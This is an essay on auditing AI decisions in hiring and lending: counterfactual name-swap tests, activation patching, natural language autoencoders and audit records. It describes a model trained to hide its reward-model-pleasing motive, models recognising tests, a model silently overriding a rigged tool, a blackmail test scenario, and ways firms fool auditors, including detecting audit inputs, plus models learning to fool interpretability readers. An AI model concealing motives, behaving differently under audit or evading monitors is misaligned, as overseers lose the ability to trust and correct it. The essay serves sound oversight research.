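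In a 40-layer model with 5,000 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, logging all 32,000 states for an 800-token application takes 320 megabytes, so logging a million applications would take 320 terabytes. Storing the exact text, the model version, the settings and any random draws takes much less space, and anyone with the weights can recompute the states from those. This works only if the provider keeps its old model versions.

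### Turning hidden states into text

Some developers already examine hidden states before they release a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a single hidden state into a few short passages of English. The company used it in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in the place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

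$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the share of the variation in hidden states that the attempts capture. This share is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state and 1 if it makes no error. Both copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote, which brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

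The training doesn't reward a description for being true, and the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur across neighbouring tokens. A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the hidden state doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means.

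### How the audit checked its findings

The best-supported finding from the Opus 4.6 audit concerns an early version that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the reply was still in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

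In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for an answer ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

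Confirming that a model recognises a test is harder when its output doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic, the figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in every test. These comparisons suggest that the descriptions probably track something real, but they don't show how strongly the model represents the possibility of a test or whether this changes its behaviour.

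The method can also miss things that are evident in the model's written reasoning. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed fewer signs of recognition than the written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic also tried the method on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known fault. Researchers had trained it to favour whatever it believed a reward model would rate highly, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They had also trained it to conceal the reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the habits.

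Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in under 3% when it couldn't, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits it found. Agents that could search the data from the first stage of training did well without the descriptions and did no better with them.

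The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers took hidden states from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for the hidden motive. When they used states from two thirds of the way through instead, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

### A proposal for banks

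Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work at Barclays but write in their own names, want banks to use similar methods. They wrote about the subject for the trade site Risk.net in September (*Beyond the black box*, Tatsat and Shater, 2026). In their earlier preprint, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), they cover credit scoring, fraud detection and trading, and acknowledge that banks have not widely adopted these techniques.

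One of their ideas is a monitor for chatbots that answer financial questions, which Bochman (2026) summarises in *Beyond the black box* from a talk Tatsat gave in April. The bank finds sparse-autoencoder features that respond to financial concepts and sets a threshold for how active they must be while the model answers. If they reach it, the customer gets the answer. If not, the system first adds information to the prompt or requires citations. This is cheap, but the features show only that the model is representing a financial topic. A model can represent interest rates well and still quote the wrong rate, so the bank would have to measure how many wrong answers the monitor lets through.

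Their patching experiment is less convincing. They gave prompts such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely" to GPT-2 small, and found that certain attention heads in layers 8 and 10 favoured the right continuation. But in their example, the corrupted prompt changes the predicted word from "increase" to "decrease" and leaves "grows" unchanged. Changing "grows" to "falls" would have tested more directly how the model uses the revenue information. GPT-2 small is also very different from any model a bank would now use to assess borrowers.

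### Access to the weights

In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also examine hidden states and fine-tune the model to see what it can do. Casper and his colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To limit the risk of leaks, a developer could run the auditors' code on its own computers without handing over the weights, or let auditors work on its premises under contract.

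The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to claim. To explain where an effect came from, she may need the training data as well as the weights, as with the Russian replies. A bank that runs an open-weight model can do both paired prompts and patching itself, but one that rents a closed model depends on the provider for patching. Bochman's notes list this dependence as a current limitation of the methods.

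The auditor also has to know that she is examining the model that made the decisions. The provider can give her a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. She can then rerun a sample of logged decisions and check that the answers match the log.

### What one check costs

Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens. Running 56 versions of an 800-token application, enough to test ten factors and every pair of them, uses about 45,000 tokens and costs 9 cents. Patching all 32,000 hidden states one at a time uses 25.6 million tokens and costs about $51 at the same price. A gradient approximation needs only a few passes, and the auditor can then run exact patches on the states that look important.

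Natural language autoencoders take more computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state. Describing every token of an 800-token application at just one layer would produce 400,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

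At these prices, a firm could run counterfactual queries on every rejection and reserve causal tracing for a small random sample and for disputed cases. Staff time would probably cost more than computation, because someone has to read the edited applications and decide whether each edit changed only what it should.

### Tests fixed in advance

An auditor who traces a decision has to specify more in advance than one who swaps names, including the comparison prompt, the measure, the tokens and the layers. If she can't specify a layer beforehand, she can use one set of applications to choose it and another to report its effect, as Lu and colleagues did when they looked for important experts.

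The firm shouldn't see the tests beforehand, or it could tune the model to pass them. The auditor can file a sealed copy of her plan with a regulator, which later checks that she followed it. She can publish old tests once she has replaced them.

### Error rates on models with known faults

A clean audit result is informative only if the audit would probably have found a fault. Suppose 10% of models have a certain hidden fault, and an audit detects it 15% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the fault is

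$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

The audit has barely changed the odds of a fault. If it detected the fault 90% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance that the fault exists to about 1.1%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would find the fault about 80% of the time, but attempts with the same tools will tend to fail for the same reasons.

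For a hiring audit, someone could fine-tune several copies of the screening model to penalise certain names by different amounts, mix them with unaltered copies, and ask the auditor to pick out the biased ones. This would show the smallest bias she can reliably detect and how often she flags an unaltered copy as biased. A planted bias may be easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training, so her success rate in this test is probably an upper limit on her success rate in real audits.

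### Repeating the tests after each update

Providers replace their models every few months, and a firm may rewrite its prompt far more often. Either change can invalidate an audit. Karvonen and Marks found, for example, that even adding a real company's details to a prompt can widen a racial gap. The firm should therefore rerun the same paired applications whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the answer format, and keep the old version until the results are in.

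Checks on internals are harder to repeat because the meaning of a direction or a feature may shift between versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of one model, though they did not study this carefully. After a larger change, the auditor would have to derive the direction again and test whether it represents what she thinks it does.

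### Decisions spread over many steps

Firms increasingly give such tasks to agents, which are models that work in many steps and use tools. A hiring agent might read the application, search the web for past employers, write notes, and pass a summary to a second model that decides. A small difference early on can change every later step. If an unchanged rerun has a 2% chance of diverging at each of 20 steps, about a third of reruns will diverge somewhere. An auditor who changes the applicant's name may then be unable to tell the effect of that change from ordinary variation.

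She can reduce this problem by recording the result of every tool call and replaying it in the second run. If the edited agent makes a search that the original never made, she has to run that search live and should mark the case in her report.

The messages between steps can also serve as mediators. Suppose the agent's notes on an applicant read "limited leadership experience" under one name and "steady progression" under another. The auditor can give the second model the notes from one run, keep everything else from the other, and see whether the decision changes. This is patching with text instead of hidden states. It needs no access to the weights, and the notes, unlike many patched states, are human-readable.

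A log of the steps is not enough without such tests. In the rigged calculation, the log would record a tool call followed by an answer, even though the answer didn't come from the tool.

### How to game an explanation

In 2021 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that a firm could train a model to give misleading counterfactual explanations. They attacked methods that search for a counterfactual by starting from an applicant's data and moving in small steps towards approval. Such a search can stop at a distant solution when a much closer one exists, and they trained models to make this happen in a controlled way.

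A firm could hide unequal treatment from an auditor's search. Suppose the auditor finds that both men and women who were refused a loan need about €5,000 more income. The firm knows a slight alteration to an application that leads the search to a smaller change, and makes it only for men, who then learn that another €250 is enough. These amounts are invented, but in the experiments on loan and crime data the favoured group's changes were up to 20 times smaller. The experiments used small networks and tables of numbers, so the attack would need adapting to a language model that reads applications. An auditor can make the attack harder by starting the search from many slightly altered copies of each application. She can also run fixed-change queries, such as adding €250 to every refused application, which don't depend on where a search stops.

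A firm could also recognise the audit. Slack and colleagues built a system to fool methods that explain a model by feeding it many altered inputs. The system detected the artificial inputs and passed them to a harmless model, but used a biased model for real people. Sengupta and colleagues cite this attack as a reason to distrust explanations that treat the model as a black box. A hiring service could do the same if 200 near-identical pairs arrived in one afternoon. The auditor should therefore send her pairs through the ordinary application system, spread over time, and also rerun real decisions from the log.

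Selective reporting takes no technical skill. In the invented audit with a 6-point gap between names, the standard error was about 2.4 points. If a firm repeated the audit on ten fresh samples and published only the smallest gap, it would typically report about 2 points, which would be accurate for that sample but not statistically significant. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the samples herself and report how many audits anyone ran. It also helps if the firm can't choose or dismiss its auditor based on the findings.

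Tools that read hidden states can be gamed in another way. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries that if developers reward models for hidden states whose descriptions look harmless, the models may learn to satisfy the reader of those descriptions. This might remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. Developers would need to keep at least one audit method out of training.

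### How far should anyone rely on the internals?

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that developers urgently need to understand the internals of their models. He compared the aim to a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He added that opaque models can't be used for some tasks, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation. The evidence that models recognise tests supports his argument. If a model behaves well because it has detected an audit, more tests of the same kind will give the same false reassurance.

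Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month that such methods will not detect deception with high reliability on their own. The tools make errors, and an investigator who finds no sign of deception can't be sure she looked everywhere. He doesn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, and recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

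Other critics would focus mostly on outcomes. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that existing explanation methods can't give doctors dependable reasons for an individual patient's result, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of a system's performance. *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, has called for a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models. The record of the internal methods partly supports these critics. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that feature dictionaries generally failed to outperform simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection.

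The outlook may have improved since. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks are far easier to read than researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. His preliminary estimate for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but cautions that the figures aren't directly comparable. Nanda doubts that knowing what each neuron usually does can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted within normal ranges of activity were hard to detect for that reason.

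The dispute is mostly about proving that a fault is absent. Showing that a fault exists is easier, because if an applicant believes she was denied an interview because of her name, a single pair of runs can show that the name changed the answer. Outcome tests like this are inexpensive and a natural place to start. Examining the model's internals becomes more useful when outcome tests are inconclusive, for example when a model seems to detect that it is being audited, or when an engineer needs to find out why a gap returned after an update.

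### The pledges of September 2026

AI companies made two sets of promises about outside scrutiny in September. Amodei proposed that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

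Neither kind of promise necessarily gives anyone access to a model's internals. An embedded evaluator could get full use of the weights or only a black-box interface, and an external auditor could examine only procedures. An evaluator's contract would have to state whether she may run her own code on hidden states, examine training data and publish what she finds. The promises also cover only the companies that build the most capable models, not a bank or an employer that uses one.

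### A record of one checked decision

The checker needs to leave a record that someone else can test. The record below continues the invented hiring example, in which a model rejected an applicant with a distinctively Black name. A logit difference above zero means the applicant gets an interview.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | No interview; logit difference −0.4 |
| Input and system | Full prompt and application, stored unaltered; model version and hash of the weights; temperature zero |
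| Plan | Edits, measure and number of runs lodged with the regulator before testing |
| Unedited reruns | 20 runs, all No, from −0.45 to −0.36 |
| Control edit | Required licence removed: −3.1, No |
| 20 White-coded names | Yes for 18; average +1.0 |
| 20 other Black-coded names | Yes for 6; average −0.3 |
| Experience | Two more years: +0.5, Yes |
| Uncertainty | Difference between the two sets of names 1.3, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.7 |
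| Restoring one state | Layer-20 state at the name, copied from a Yes run at +1.2: −0.4 rises to +0.9 |
| Damaging states in that Yes run | The same state alone: +1.2 falls to +0.9; states at the name and the email address together: +1.2 falls to −0.3 |
| Check for unusual activity | Clamping later neurons to their normal range lowers the restored result from +0.9 to +0.8 |
| Everything else tried | Layer chosen on 50 other applications, after testing all 40 layers; no unreported tests on this one |
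| Limits | One application, prompt and model version; race not separated from class; recruiter's part not tested; other internal routes possible |

Any change of name may flip some answers, so the evidence of a group difference is the contrast between 18 and 6. Testing both states together shows that the email address provides a second route, which the auditor would have missed if she had reported only the restored state.

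The applicant doesn't need most of this. She could receive two sentences: "When we replaced your name with 20 distinctively White names and changed nothing else of substance, the model offered an interview 18 times. Two more years of experience would also have changed its answer." The firm can reconsider her application on that evidence before anyone agrees on the circuit.
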